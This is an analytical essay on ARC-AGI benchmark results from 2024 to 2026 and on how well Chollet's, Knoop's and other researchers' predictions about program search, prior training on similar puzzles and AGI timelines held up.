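In one game with extending arms, for example, Astra wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Here 8 and 10 stand for arms of particular colors, and the line is a plan for setting their lengths one step at a time. Elsewhere Astra recorded which screen position operated which control, or where its character stood, which way it faced and whether it was carrying anything. ARC Prize called these notes "compact symbolic world models" and stressed that the shorthand was not a full programming language.

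ARC Prize also tested Astra in a setup called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code, and it built its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding a route, added one for combat and another for moving guards, and then wrote a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. Some of these tools searched for good moves in a game whose rules Astra had already worked out, whereas Chollet had forecast a search for the rules themselves.

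Chollet reviewed the report before publication, and its emphasis on symbolic models fits his view, although ARC Prize did not present the finding as proof that program search was right. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that neural networks need symbolic methods, found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product creates and manipulates symbolic world models. Physics Forums user gleem quotes his post in *On Progress Toward AGI*.

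Marcus had made a similar argument a year earlier in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025). He argued that neural networks and classical symbolic AI have complementary strengths, and that the leading companies were quietly combining them. He counted the models' use of tools for running code as an example.

As far as OpenAI has disclosed, nobody built a symbolic engine into Astra. It is a general language model that invented its own notation. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was general too. OpenAI points out that it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics, as well as playing these games. Astra is evidence for the view, held by advocates of neural networks, that engineers don't have to supply the symbolic machinery. Few of those advocates ever denied that a network could learn to use symbols.

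The notes may also matter less than they seem to. With the Standard harness, Astra could keep only its notes from one move to the next, but it got its nearly perfect scores when it could also keep its private reasoning. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether that reasoning looks like the notes. A person who had to write down everything worth remembering would probably use a compact shorthand too.

### A prediction or a label?

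Lining the systems up against the three parts of the forecast shows where it succeeded.

| System | Score | Adapts to each task | Writes an explicit program | Searches among programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force, 2020 | About 20%, ARC-AGI-1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The ARChitects, 2024 | 53.5%, ARC-AGI-1 | Yes | No | No |
| o3 preview, 2024 | 87.5%, ARC-AGI-1 | Yes | Only if English counts | Disputed |
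| NVARC, 2025 | 24.03%, ARC-AGI-2 | Yes | No | No |
| AlexNot, 2026 | 13.33%, ARC-AGI-2 (public) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Zeng and colleagues' harness, 2026 | 95.35%, ARC-AGI-3 (public) | Yes | Yes | Revises one as it plays |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | 99.9%, ARC-AGI-3 | Yes | Only shorthand notes | No sign of it |

In June 2024, when most of the industry's effort was going into larger base LLMs, Chollet correctly predicted that progress would require systems that adapt to each task.

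The specific recipe did much less well. Systems that clearly followed it, such as Greenblatt's GPT-4o experiment and AlexNot, showed that it works but never held the top verified score for long. Most of the record scores came from language models with long chains of thought or from test-time training. Knoop had doubted that language models "in their exact form" would be part of a winning system. Nearly all the winning systems were built around language models, although these had a great deal of added training.

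Chollet and his colleagues can avoid this verdict only by broadening the meaning of "program". In 2019 Chollet outlined a search for programs in a small formal language. By mid-2024 he accepted a language model writing thousands of Python scripts as program search. By that December he also counted chains of thought in English as programs, and by January 2026 he and his colleagues counted the parameters of a neural network. If adjusting parameters counts as improving a program, then all deep learning is program search, including the pretraining Chollet said would not be enough.

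He could fairly answer that he did not invent the broad meaning later, since his 2019 definition uses algorithmic information theory, in which any procedure that turns inputs into outputs is a program. But the broad version of the forecast rules out almost nothing except models that answer in one pass without adapting, and he had already predicted separately that those would fail. The forecast would also have been little help to someone deciding what to build in 2024, because the literal version meant building a search engine for a formal language, guided by a neural network, while the broad version meant doing what OpenAI was already doing.

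## Whether the scores show adaptation or prior training on similar puzzles

A model can score well on ARC by working out each puzzle's rule during the test, or by training on so many similar puzzles beforehand that few of the rules are new to it. Either method can produce the same score. In December 2025, ARC Prize argued that such training explained part of the leading models' success on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The argument depends on knowledge coverage, meaning how densely a model's training data samples the kind of task in the test. If coverage is dense enough, a high score is weak evidence that the model could handle a new kind of problem.

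### How a model could practice for a hidden test

Keeping puzzles private stops a model from memorizing the answers, but its developer can still train it on other puzzles of the same kind. *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation's April 2026 paper, describes a simple way to do this training.

1. The model writes new puzzles in the style of the public ones. In one, for example, the largest shape might move to the nearest wall.
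2. The model tries to solve each puzzle from its example grids, writing out a chain of thought.
3. Software checks the answer, which is easy because a grid either matches the correct one or doesn't.
4. The developer trains the model on the chains of thought that led to correct answers, and the loop starts again.

The Foundation thinks this loop could produce millions of puzzles, enough to reduce or even remove the need to adapt during the test.

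Prior training on similar puzzles is a more plausible explanation for the scores when there are fewer possible rules to cover. As a rough illustration, if every rule combined two of 100 basic operations, there would be 10,000 rules, and a million practice puzzles would cover each about 100 times. If every rule combined five operations, there would be 10 billion rules, and a million puzzles would cover at most one in 10,000. A model might still solve the others by recombining pieces it had practiced, but that would itself involve some adaptation. Prior training is therefore a more convincing explanation for ARC-AGI-1 than for ARC-AGI-2, where puzzles often combine several rules.

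NVARC won the 2025 contest with a 4-billion-parameter model openly trained on generated puzzles. The model also kept training during the test, so its prior training doesn't account for its whole score.

### Gemini and the color code

ARC Prize's main evidence that commercial models had absorbed ARC data comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC stores each color as a digit, and the testers gave the model only the digits, in a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor colors. Yet the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)", which both match ARC's color code. Guessing among ten colors would get both right about once in 90 tries, so the model had almost certainly learned the code in training.

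This is good evidence that Gemini had seen ARC puzzles before and recognized the format, but much weaker evidence that Google had trained it on huge numbers of generated puzzles. The puzzles have been public since 2019, and the contest's rules allow training on the public training set. Knowing that 3 means green also doesn't help with working out where a shape should move. A better test would be to present the same puzzles in an unfamiliar format and see how far the score falls.

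ARC Prize said it could not tell whether the overlap was accidental or intentional, and *ARC Prize 2025* adds that the organization could not measure how much the overlap had helped. Exposure to public puzzles is not enough to produce high scores, because base LLMs were still doing badly on ARC-AGI-1 in 2026 even though their developers had the same access to the puzzles.

### What would have counted against the explanation

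High scores on ARC-AGI-2's hidden puzzles could not have ruled out prior training on similar puzzles, which ARC Prize came to suspect. ARC Prize had balanced its sets so that a gap between public and hidden scores would point to prior exposure, but a model that had practiced on millions of similar puzzles would do equally well on every set.

Yi-Chia Chen's 91.25% in the 2026 contest is better evidence of adaptation, but it isn't decisive either. A leak can't explain it, because the private puzzles never leave the contest. But Chen could have generated puzzles to train on, as NVARC did. ARC Prize gives the contest's budget as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, which limits spending during the test but not training beforehand. Unlike a commercial model's code, Chen's is public, so outsiders can investigate.

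Some puzzles in each test can be solved without prior training on similar ones. Without such training, CompressARC solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1 but only 4% of ARC-AGI-2, and AlexNot solved about 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. All three scores are far below 85%.

The Foundation described a test that could count against its explanation. In April 2026 it wrote that measuring true generalization would require hidden tasks that differ from the public ones. It had built ARC-AGI-3 that way, with hidden games that use a wider range of mechanics than the public ones and overlap little with them. When the Foundation wrote this, no leading model had scored above 1%, so it did not tailor the standard to a known result.

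Five months later GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games. Other systems did well under harder conditions. Tufa Labs scored 72.56% in the offline contest, and Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 81.2% with the Standard harness, which discards a model's private reasoning after every move. We should not see these results if good scores required test tasks that closely resembled the public examples.

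A skeptic could still say that the companies trained their models on many generated games resembling ARC-AGI-3. The April paper had already listed this as a form of overfitting, so the objection would not be an after-the-fact excuse. Outsiders can't rule it out because the companies don't publish their training data.

There are reasons to doubt that prior training on similar puzzles explains most of the result. On its low reasoning setting, Astra scored 98.0% when it could keep its private reasoning from move to move and 17.5% when it couldn't. A player that already knew the games should be hurt less by forgetting what it had just learned, although it would still lose track of its plans. The designers had also rejected games that a single short program could solve together. If a model learned from thousands of practice games how to work out a very different one in fewer moves than people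 need, it would have learned something fairly general.

ARC Prize did not blame lookalike games either. Its September report called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization".

Chollet told Patel in June 2024, before any model did well, that training on similar puzzles could raise a model's scores. ARC Prize applied this explanation to ARC-AGI-2 when the best commercial model was at 37.6%. Nobody could check it, because ARC Prize never estimated what the scores would have been without that training. The explanation is probably partly right about ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but the ARC-AGI-3 results contradict it as a general account of what reasoning models can do.

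### Where the skeptics expected AI to succeed

The same argument led to a broader claim about which work AI could take over. In December 2025 ARC Prize wrote that reasoning models could reliably automate any kind of task, with "no new science needed", if the underlying model knew enough about the subject and the task provided a reliable signal of whether an answer was correct. Four months later the Foundation called for "exact correctness feedback" and used the term "verifiable domains" for subjects that offer it. Much of programming is verifiable because a computer can run and test the code, but there is no such test for a good eulogy.

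ARC Prize pointed to a gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score at the ICPC, a university programming contest. It found the models' dependence on knowledge strange because, in its view, human reasoning does not depend on domain knowledge. That goes too far, since nobody proves new theorems in number theory without years of study. But people can start reasoning about an unfamiliar game within minutes, which is probably closer to what ARC Prize meant and is also what ARC-AGI-3 tested.

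As worded, the claim is optimistic. It predicts where AI will succeed, so it would be wrong if AI kept failing in a subject that met both conditions. The skeptical part is the suggestion that AI will struggle everywhere else, which the April paper makes by giving the models' "limited ability to cover novel domains" as a key reason they fall short of AGI. Astra's success at unfamiliar games counts against that suggestion, at least if "domain" means something narrower than "small video games".

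The most pessimistic statement came from ARC Prize, which wrote in December 2025 that machines that could adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation were "well within the realm of science fiction". By April 2026 its wording had softened to "still well outside our reach".

### The proofs of 2026

AI systems then started solving famous open problems in mathematics. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, lists the main events. In May, an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. OpenAI followed in September with a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it answered hundreds of other open questions. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The 167-year-old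 hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field.

Mathematics meets both of ARC Prize's conditions unusually well. A model can learn a great deal from the results mathematicians have published over centuries, and proofs can be checked exactly. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives a definition that goes back to David Hilbert, in which a proof is a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones. If the list already contains "A" and "A implies B", the next line may be "B". A computer can check each line this way without understanding it.

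Lean is a programming language that can check proofs. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines of Lean that no human has read through. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematical library certified it within a day. People still have to confirm that the final statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is short. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that OpenAI had also put its Navier-Stokes results fully into Lean. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working with Alpöge on related problems, held back one result because its Lean check had not finished.

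Because Lean checks each proof, a model can also practice proving statements and train on the attempts that pass, just as it could with generated ARC puzzles.

The 2026 proofs support the first half of the skeptics' claim. ARC Prize correctly expected "a steady drum beat of exciting new results" over the next 12 to 24 months, including new scientific knowledge, though that phrase understates a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, wrote in a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. He expects the methods to generalize to "anything you can definitely test". ARC Prize drew nearly the same boundary, though he considers it far more alarming.

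The half about invention is harder to judge. People chose these problems, and VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that human researchers still supply the initial strategies. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should give people insight, which these proofs don't. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said of the Riemann hypothesis, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

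Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which fits badly with the April paper's statement that the latest models "remain bottlenecked by human intelligence". In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) thinks people will look back on the proof as the moment they realized AI had overtaken humans in mathematics. Yudkowsky adds that people could once suspect AI of solving just the famous problems that happened to suit it. That suspicion is hard to apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because it was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign.

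Proving an old conjecture is not a paradigm shift in the usual sense of something like a new concept that changes how a field works. The proof may contain such a concept, but nobody will know until someone has understood its 17 million lines. The skeptics' statement about invention is therefore unresolved, and it is hard to resolve because they didn't say what would count. VentureBeat also mentions a candidate AI-assisted theory of quantum gravity. If it held up, it would be a much better counterexample. It would also test the condition about exact checks, because a theory of gravity has to match nature, which no program like Lean can verify.

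The Foundation's next test may help distinguish adaptation from prior training on similar puzzles. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 will target an "invention gap", using tasks that require solvers to come up with new ideas, not only apply known ones.

### What a solved puzzle costs

The skeptics' definition is about efficiency, which is easiest to measure in money. The newsletter *reasoning for a tenth of a cent* covers BDH-CQ, a model with 150 million parameters from the AI lab Pathway that solves 29.5% of ARC-AGI-1 at $0.0007 per puzzle. The newsletter compares it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on its low setting, which scores 34.2% and costs 11 times as much. The newsletter draws on Pathway's own materials, so the choice of comparison may flatter BDH-CQ.

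| System | Test | Score | Cost per puzzle | Cost per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, low setting (2024) | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% | $26 | $34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low setting (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | 34.2% | $0.008 | $0.02 |
| BDH-CQ (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | 29.5% | $0.0007 | $0.002 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% | $2.20 | $5.85 |
| NVARC (2025) | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% | $0.20 | $0.83 |
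| AlexNot (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 (public) | 13.33% | $0.000035 | $0.0003 |

Dividing the cost per puzzle by the share solved allows a comparison between systems with different scores. o3 cost $26 per puzzle and solved 75.7%, which is about $34 per solved puzzle. Luna cost $0.0077 per puzzle and solved 34.2%, which is a little over two cents per solved puzzle. That is about 1,500 times cheaper than o3, less than two years later.

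That ratio exaggerates the progress in two ways. Luna solves less than half as many puzzles as o3, and presumably the easier ones, whereas o3's cost includes the hard ones. OpenAI had also cut Luna's prices by 80% in July, which didn't make the model any better at learning. Without the price cut, the ratio is about 300.

More reasoning can lower the total cost of a run when a model has to learn as it goes. With the Standard harness on ARC-AGI-3, Astra's run with no reasoning cost $49,791, nearly twice as much as its run at the maximum reasoning setting, and scored far lower. The maximum setting may have been cheaper because the model wasted fewer moves.

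### How much practice each system needed

Chollet's formula divides by priors and experience, not by dollars. For small networks, researchers can at least count the experience.

Mithil Vakde wants to find out how much a standard neural network can learn from very little data. Vakde's *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI* (December 2025) described a 28-million-parameter network that solved 27.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles after two hours of training, at a total cost of $2. Training the 7-million-parameter Tiny Recursive Model cost 333 times as much, which implies nearly $700. Eleven weeks later, an improved version of Vakde's network reached 44% for 67 cents, close to the Tiny Recursive Model's 45%.

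Vakde trains the network from scratch on about a thousand puzzles, including the example pairs of the test puzzles but not their answers. The score rose without extra practice material, which is real progress by Chollet's measure. But knowledge coverage matters here too, since Vakde points out that the training puzzles contain every concept the evaluation puzzles need.

Another experiment comes close to separating prior training from adaptation. *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints*, by N8python, provides a series of networks with the exact number of tokens each had trained on. One with 50 million parameters scored 0.75% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles after 100 million tokens and 9% after 3 billion. When the 3-billion-token version also trained during the test and pooled its answers to 128 altered versions of the puzzles, it scored 47.75%. Some of the gain came from having more guesses, but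 most of the final score depended on what the network did during the test. A larger network, with 440 million parameters, reached 9.25% after only 800 million tokens, which fits Chollet's remark that bigger models learn new patterns from fewer examples.

The network with 76 million parameters that reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard in 2026 is harder to interpret. The Tiny Recursive Model scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2 the year before, so small networks have clearly improved. But "trained from scratch" only means that a network started with random parameters. It could then have trained on a thousand puzzles or on millions of generated ones, and Faisal's report doesn't give the number.

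Almost nothing is public about how the models with the highest scores were trained. OpenAI has not said how much text or how many puzzles Astra was trained on, or whether its training included games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Knowing the total amount of text would not be enough to apply Chollet's formula, which counts only information relevant to the task. Text about cooking, for example, should count for little in a game about pipes. It is also uncertain how much relevant experience the human players had. The people at the testing center had never seen the games, but they had decades of experience with objects, tools and often video games. The most useful number OpenAI could publish is how many generated games, if any, Astra was trained on before it played the ARC-AGI-3 games.

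## How the skeptics' dates for AGI moved

Chollet's definition of intelligence implies no date for AGI, but he has offered several. In mid-2024 he thought AGI was about ten years away, and by August 2025 he had cut that to about five. In March 2026 he expected it in 2030 or the early 2030s, around the release of ARC-AGI-6 or ARC-AGI-7. After GPT-6 Astra nearly mastered ARC-AGI-3 that September, he reportedly moved his forecast earlier again. All these dates use the Foundation's definition of AGI.

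### The dates as calendar years

Forecasts given as a number of years from now have to be adjusted for when they were made before they can be compared. Chollet's estimate of the time until AGI fell from ten years in June 2024 to five years in August 2025. About 1.2 years of that drop came from the 14 months that had passed, and the other 3.8 or so came from a change of mind.

| When he held the view | His forecast | Calendar year | Change from the previous forecast | Change per year elapsed |
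|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 (as he recalled it in August 2025) | About ten years | Mid-2034 | — | — |
| August 2025 | About five years | August 2030 | 3.8 years earlier | 3.3 years earlier |
| March 2026 | 2030 or the early 2030s | Mid-2030 to mid-2032 | Between no change and 1.9 years later | Between no change and about 3 years later |
| September 2026 | Earlier than before | No year given | Earlier | Unknown |

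The first row is the least reliable because it comes from Chollet's memory 14 months later, and people who have changed their minds can misremember by how much. But a ten-year estimate fits what he told Patel at the time, when he called language models an off-ramp on the path to AGI and thought reasoning would be very hard to build.

The third row is based on reading "the early 2030s" as running to mid-2032. On that reading, his forecast either did not change between August 2025 and March 2026 or moved slightly later. The shift may not be real, because "about five years" could easily mean four to seven, which in August 2025 already covered 2029 to 2032. The rate in the last column is even less reliable for this row, because it is a small, uncertain change divided by only seven months.

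### Why he halved his estimate in 2025

The change began with OpenAI's o3. On the day of the preview, Chollet wrote, "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3" (quoted on Simon Willison's blog, 2024). Eight months later he described how his own AGI date had changed, though he may have changed it much sooner.

His reason was test-time adaptation. Models had started to adapt to a new task while working on it, which he had thought the field did not know how to do. He did not credit larger models, and continued to say that pretraining had stalled. Presumably, his earlier forecast had allowed some years for someone to work out how to make a machine adapt, and he could drop those years once a machine did it, even at great expense.

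He had also said before his 2025 revision that something like this would change his mind. He told Patel that a score of 80% on ARC within a year would quite possibly put the field on track for AGI.

Chollet's reasoning supports a shorter estimate but doesn't determine how much shorter. He could have gone from ten years to seven, or to two, on the same evidence. His five-year estimate also included time to develop the parts he still thought were missing, above all program search. Some people accept his criticisms of language models but reject his date as far too soon, since he could be right about what the models lack and wrong about how quickly anyone will supply it.

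He could shorten his timeline without giving up his doubts about scaling, which were common. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, cites a March 2025 survey by the AAAI, a scientific society for AI research. Of 475 researchers, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

### Why he moved again in 2026

The second change came from the speed of progress on interactive games. In February 2026, a month before ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet wrote that he expected leading models to score close to the maximum on it in "about one year". He added that they did very badly with a minimal harness at the time, but that scores would rise quickly if the big companies targeted the test directly. After Astra's result, he wrote that progress had been "about 2x faster than I anticipated". Users of the Hacker News forum quoted both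 posts in replies to a comment by intenex.

His factor of two is about right. Astra reached its near-perfect score a little over five months after the launch, 2.3 times as fast as if it had taken a year. Counting from his February post, it took between six and seven months, about 1.8 times as fast.

Chollet treated the test as beaten, which makes his original forecast wrong by his own account. He could have defended it by pointing out that he had mentioned a minimal harness in February and that Astra scored only 62.7% with the Standard one. Under that reading the forecast is unresolved, because by December 2026 the best scores with the Standard harness were still around 80% and the year he had allowed was not over.

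Some Hacker News commenters doubted that the miss meant much. One asked whether six months is really so different from a year, and another objected to treating an offhand remark as a measure of how fast AI is speeding up. They have a point about a single benchmark, where an error of half a year is minor, but the error matters much more if progress toward AGI is also twice as fast as Chollet thought. Mid-2030 is about 51 months after March 2026, and halving that time gives the spring of 2028. Halving the time to mid-2032 gives the spring of 2029. Chollet has not endorsed this calculation, which only illustrates how much the date depends on whether he underestimated progress on one test or AI progress in general.

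He said the timing in his forecast would depend on how much companies explicitly targeted the test, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much OpenAI did. If Astra trained on thousands of similar games, the quick result would be better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than of how near AGI is.

His current forecast for AGI itself is unclear. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese summary of a report in The Decoder, says that he now expects AGI sooner than he did before, but gives no year. His most quoted remarks are about the benchmark and don't give a year for AGI either.

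### Counting in test versions

In March he also forecast that AGI would arrive around the sixth or seventh version of the test. Under the standard he proposed after o3, he was in effect guessing how many more times his team could design tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI.

If ARC Prize keeps to its plan of roughly one version a year, ARC-AGI-6 will appear in spring 2029 and ARC-AGI-7 in spring 2030, which matches the earlier end of his range.

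The problem with this way of counting is that the tests now become obsolete faster than ARC Prize replaces them. The first version lasted five years, the second less than 15 months and the third a little over five months. If the fourth is released in spring 2027 and lasts until autumn, there will be a half-year wait for the fifth. The date of ARC-AGI-6 would then depend mostly on how fast a small foundation can write puzzles, so "around ARC-AGI-6" is a poor estimate of the date unless the designers speed up too.

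### Knoop's refusal to name a year

Knoop has predicted when the ARC benchmark would be solved but has been more guarded about AGI. He based his clearest forecast, for an 85% score on the original puzzles, on his rule "the longer it goes, the longer it goes". In its simplest form, the rule implies that a benchmark will take as long again to solve as it has already gone unsolved. ARC was about four and a half years old in June 2024, so that would have meant a solution at the end of 2028. Given enough computing power, o3 reached 85% in December 2024.

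The same rule is no help with AGI, because its estimate depends almost entirely on the starting date. If the count starts in 1956, when researchers first met under the name "artificial intelligence", the problem had gone unsolved for 68 years by 2024, which would put AGI in the 2090s. Starting from the first large language models would put it in the late 2020s.

In September 2026 Knoop said that there was not enough evidence to call Astra AGI. The same week, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Greg Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached it. The two men were using different standards. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Knoop's main reason is that Astra can make sense of an unfamiliar environment and pursue goals inside it, but has not shown that it can invent new concepts or research programs. It also reports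 that Brockman described AGI as more of a mission or a spiritual concept, which cannot be dated, so only Knoop's view can turn out wrong.

Knoop's standard may also be stricter than Chollet's. Most people never invent a research program, so an AI could match ordinary people at every task ARC Prize can devise and still not meet Knoop's standard. If his standard is stricter, Chollet could announce AGI some years before Knoop.

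### Do the revisions show that he reacted too slowly?

A good forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of their own next revision. Someone who says AGI will arrive in 2034 but expects to say 2030 a year from now already believes the evidence points to 2030, and should say so now. A forecaster whose dates keep moving in the same direction has probably responded too weakly to each piece of news and had to catch up later.

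Chollet's AGI dates are only weak evidence of this. In 2025 he moved his date earlier, in March 2026 he left it unchanged or moved it later, and in September he moved it earlier again. Even a perfect forecaster who made two independent revisions would make both in the same direction half the time.

Four benchmark forecasts were also too pessimistic about AI. Chollet doubted that a model would reach 80% on ARC within a year, and one did in six months. Knoop expected 85% to take years. Chollet expected ARC-AGI-3 to last twice as long as it did, and ARC Prize expected people to stay more efficient than AI. If errors in either direction were equally likely, four misses would all be in the same direction one time in eight. But this calculation exaggerates the evidence, because o3 caused the first two misses and Astra caused the other two. It also leaves out the forecasts that were right, such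 as Chollet's prediction that o3 would score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2.

One possible excuse for this pattern is that a discovery like test-time reasoning arrives all at once. A forecaster could reasonably give it a small chance each year and still not be slow to react when it happened. Their date for AGI should drift later with each year that passes without the discovery, then jump earlier when it arrives, so a few big jumps toward the present would be expected.

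That excuse works well for 2025 but less well for 2026. By the time ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet knew that reasoning models could adapt, and he had watched ARC-AGI-2 scores rise from 3% to over 50% within nine months, so rapid progress on a new test was no longer the same kind of surprise. He expected ARC-AGI-3 to last about a year, much less than the five years the first test had lasted, but progress was faster still.

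### Did OpenAI set AGI back by five to ten years?

In the June 2024 interview with Patel, Chollet said that OpenAI had set progress toward AGI back by five to ten years. He said this was because OpenAI had led the top laboratories to stop publishing their best research, and because language models had drawn away money and people that might have gone to other ideas.

The remark resurfaced on 3 October 2026, a month after Astra's result, when Afifi-Sabet featured it as TechRadar's quote of the day. Voss repeated it nine days later, noting that it dated from 2024. By then Chollet had shortened his timeline at least once, and twice according to the press, so readers who took the remark as his current opinion of the field were probably misled.

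The claim is a counterfactual, so nobody can check it directly. Researchers can check whether laboratories published less after 2020 and whether funding for other approaches shrank, but neither finding would show that the delay was five years rather than one, or that there was any delay. The investment that language models attracted also paid for the computing power and engineers behind o3.

The remark seems inconsistent with his dates. In mid-2024 he expected AGI around 2034, so without the setback it would have arrived between 2024 and 2029. The early end of that range is roughly the month of the interview, which is very hard to believe when, by his own account, nobody in the field knew how to make machines reason about something new.

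GPT-3 came out in mid-2020, four years before the interview, so even if every AI researcher had dropped every other idea that day, the field would have lost only four years of work by then. His estimate of five to ten years must therefore include damage that he expected to continue after 2024, perhaps because a generation of students was learning only one approach.

Within months, though, the field had turned to test-time adaptation, which was close to what he wanted, and the system that persuaded him came from OpenAI. His later dates fit a much smaller setback than the one he described. If he still believed OpenAI had delayed AGI by ten years, his date of 2030 would mean that AGI would otherwise have arrived in 2020, when the best program could solve only a fifth of the original ARC puzzles. The simplest reading is that he was speaking loosely, out of frustration with the state of research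 at the time. He may instead think the setback was real but reasoning models have since made up for most of it.

### How others' dates moved

In 2024, Patel argued the case of friends who expected AGI within a couple of years, so by about mid-2026. By the Foundation's definition, they were too early. Chollet's forecast at the time was mid-2034, so if AGI arrives before mid-2030, the midpoint between the two dates, the friends were closer than he was. In March 2026, Chollet's forecast was at or just past that midpoint. If he has since moved it even slightly earlier, he now roughly agrees that their 2024 guess was about as good as his, or better.

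Some people who build AI systems expected AGI later than Chollet did. In October 2025, two months after Chollet said it was five years away, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel that it was still a decade away. Willison notes that Karpathy was thinking of AI agents that one could hire and work with like an employee or an intern. That is closer to the economic definition of AGI, which Knoop thought in 2024 might be met soon. Chollet's definition is harder to meet, yet he expected AGI about five years sooner than Karpathy did.

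The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, started with much shorter timelines. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described AI systems overtaking human experts within a few years. Voss reports that in January 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for AGI, the year by which he gave it an even chance of arriving, from 2027 to 2034 because of slow real-world progress and practical limits on scaling. Voss's article is on a small news site, and the 2034 date may be for superintelligence, which the group forecasts separately, so his AGI date may have moved less. If the 2034 date for AGI is right, for a few months in early 2026 Chollet expected AGI sooner than Kokotajlo, one of the people best known for warning that it was close.

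In November 2026, all of the group's authors wrote in the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development by a lot. Previously, the author who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. The update also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

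Dates that move later and then back again raise the question of whether the forecasters reacted too strongly each time, and do not suggest under-reaction. If a forecaster updates correctly, the squares of the revisions should add up, on average, to the reduction in their uncertainty, measured as variance. Taken at face value, a move of seven years out and seven years back gives 49 + 49 = 98, which would be normal for someone whose first estimate had a standard deviation of about ten years. Chollet's one measurable revision, of 3.8 years, gives about 14, which would be normal for a standard deviation of a little under four years.

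Ten years of uncertainty is a lot, but reasonable for a forecast of when AGI will arrive. The shift would look like an overreaction only if the forecasters had claimed to know the date much more precisely. The comparison is also rough because the January and November dates may refer to different milestones.

The two groups shortened their forecasts within about ten weeks of each other, on different evidence. Chollet responded to how quickly a model learned games it had never seen. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at a leading laboratory. That estimate is better evidence of when AI will replace researchers, but Astra's games are more relevant to Chollet's definition. A model could speed up research a great deal by doing familiar work quickly, without learning new things as efficiently as a person does.

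## Other researchers who argue from learning efficiency

Yann LeCun, Ilya Sutskever, Dwarkesh Patel and Melanie Mitchell, along with people outside the field, have used versions of Chollet and Knoop's argument to predict AI's progress from how inefficiently it learns. None of them runs the ARC Prize, so their records help show whether its founders' mistakes came from the argument itself or only from how they used it.

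### LeCun's teenage driver

LeCun points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than a self-driving car needs. His comparison leaves out the priors that Chollet's formula includes. Before the first lesson, a teenager has already spent years watching things move and getting around obstacles.

Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, made this objection in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that at five he could probably recognize cars well enough to drive, and that evolution may have supplied much of that ability. He thought mathematics and programming were a better comparison because they are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. Because people still learn them with relatively little practice, he concluded that humans may have a better way of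 learning. Evolution could still have helped indirectly, since a child born with notions of objects and small numbers has a head start in arithmetic.

LeCun's most checkable claim dates from 2022, when he argued that language models could not learn physical common sense from text. His example was that an object sitting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He thought this was too obvious for anyone to write down, so even a vastly larger model would never learn it. By 2023, language models were correctly answering questions about this. The text they learn from evidently contains enough indirect clues about how objects behave. But answering a question about a table is much easier than moving one, so the example is little evidence about whether text alone could train a household robot.

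### Sutskever's age of research

Sutskever still agreed with LeCun's conclusion. He told Patel that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and described two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thought the models were like the first, only more so. This would explain why they did so well on tests but still made strange mistakes at work. He described a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

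He made three forecasts in the interview.

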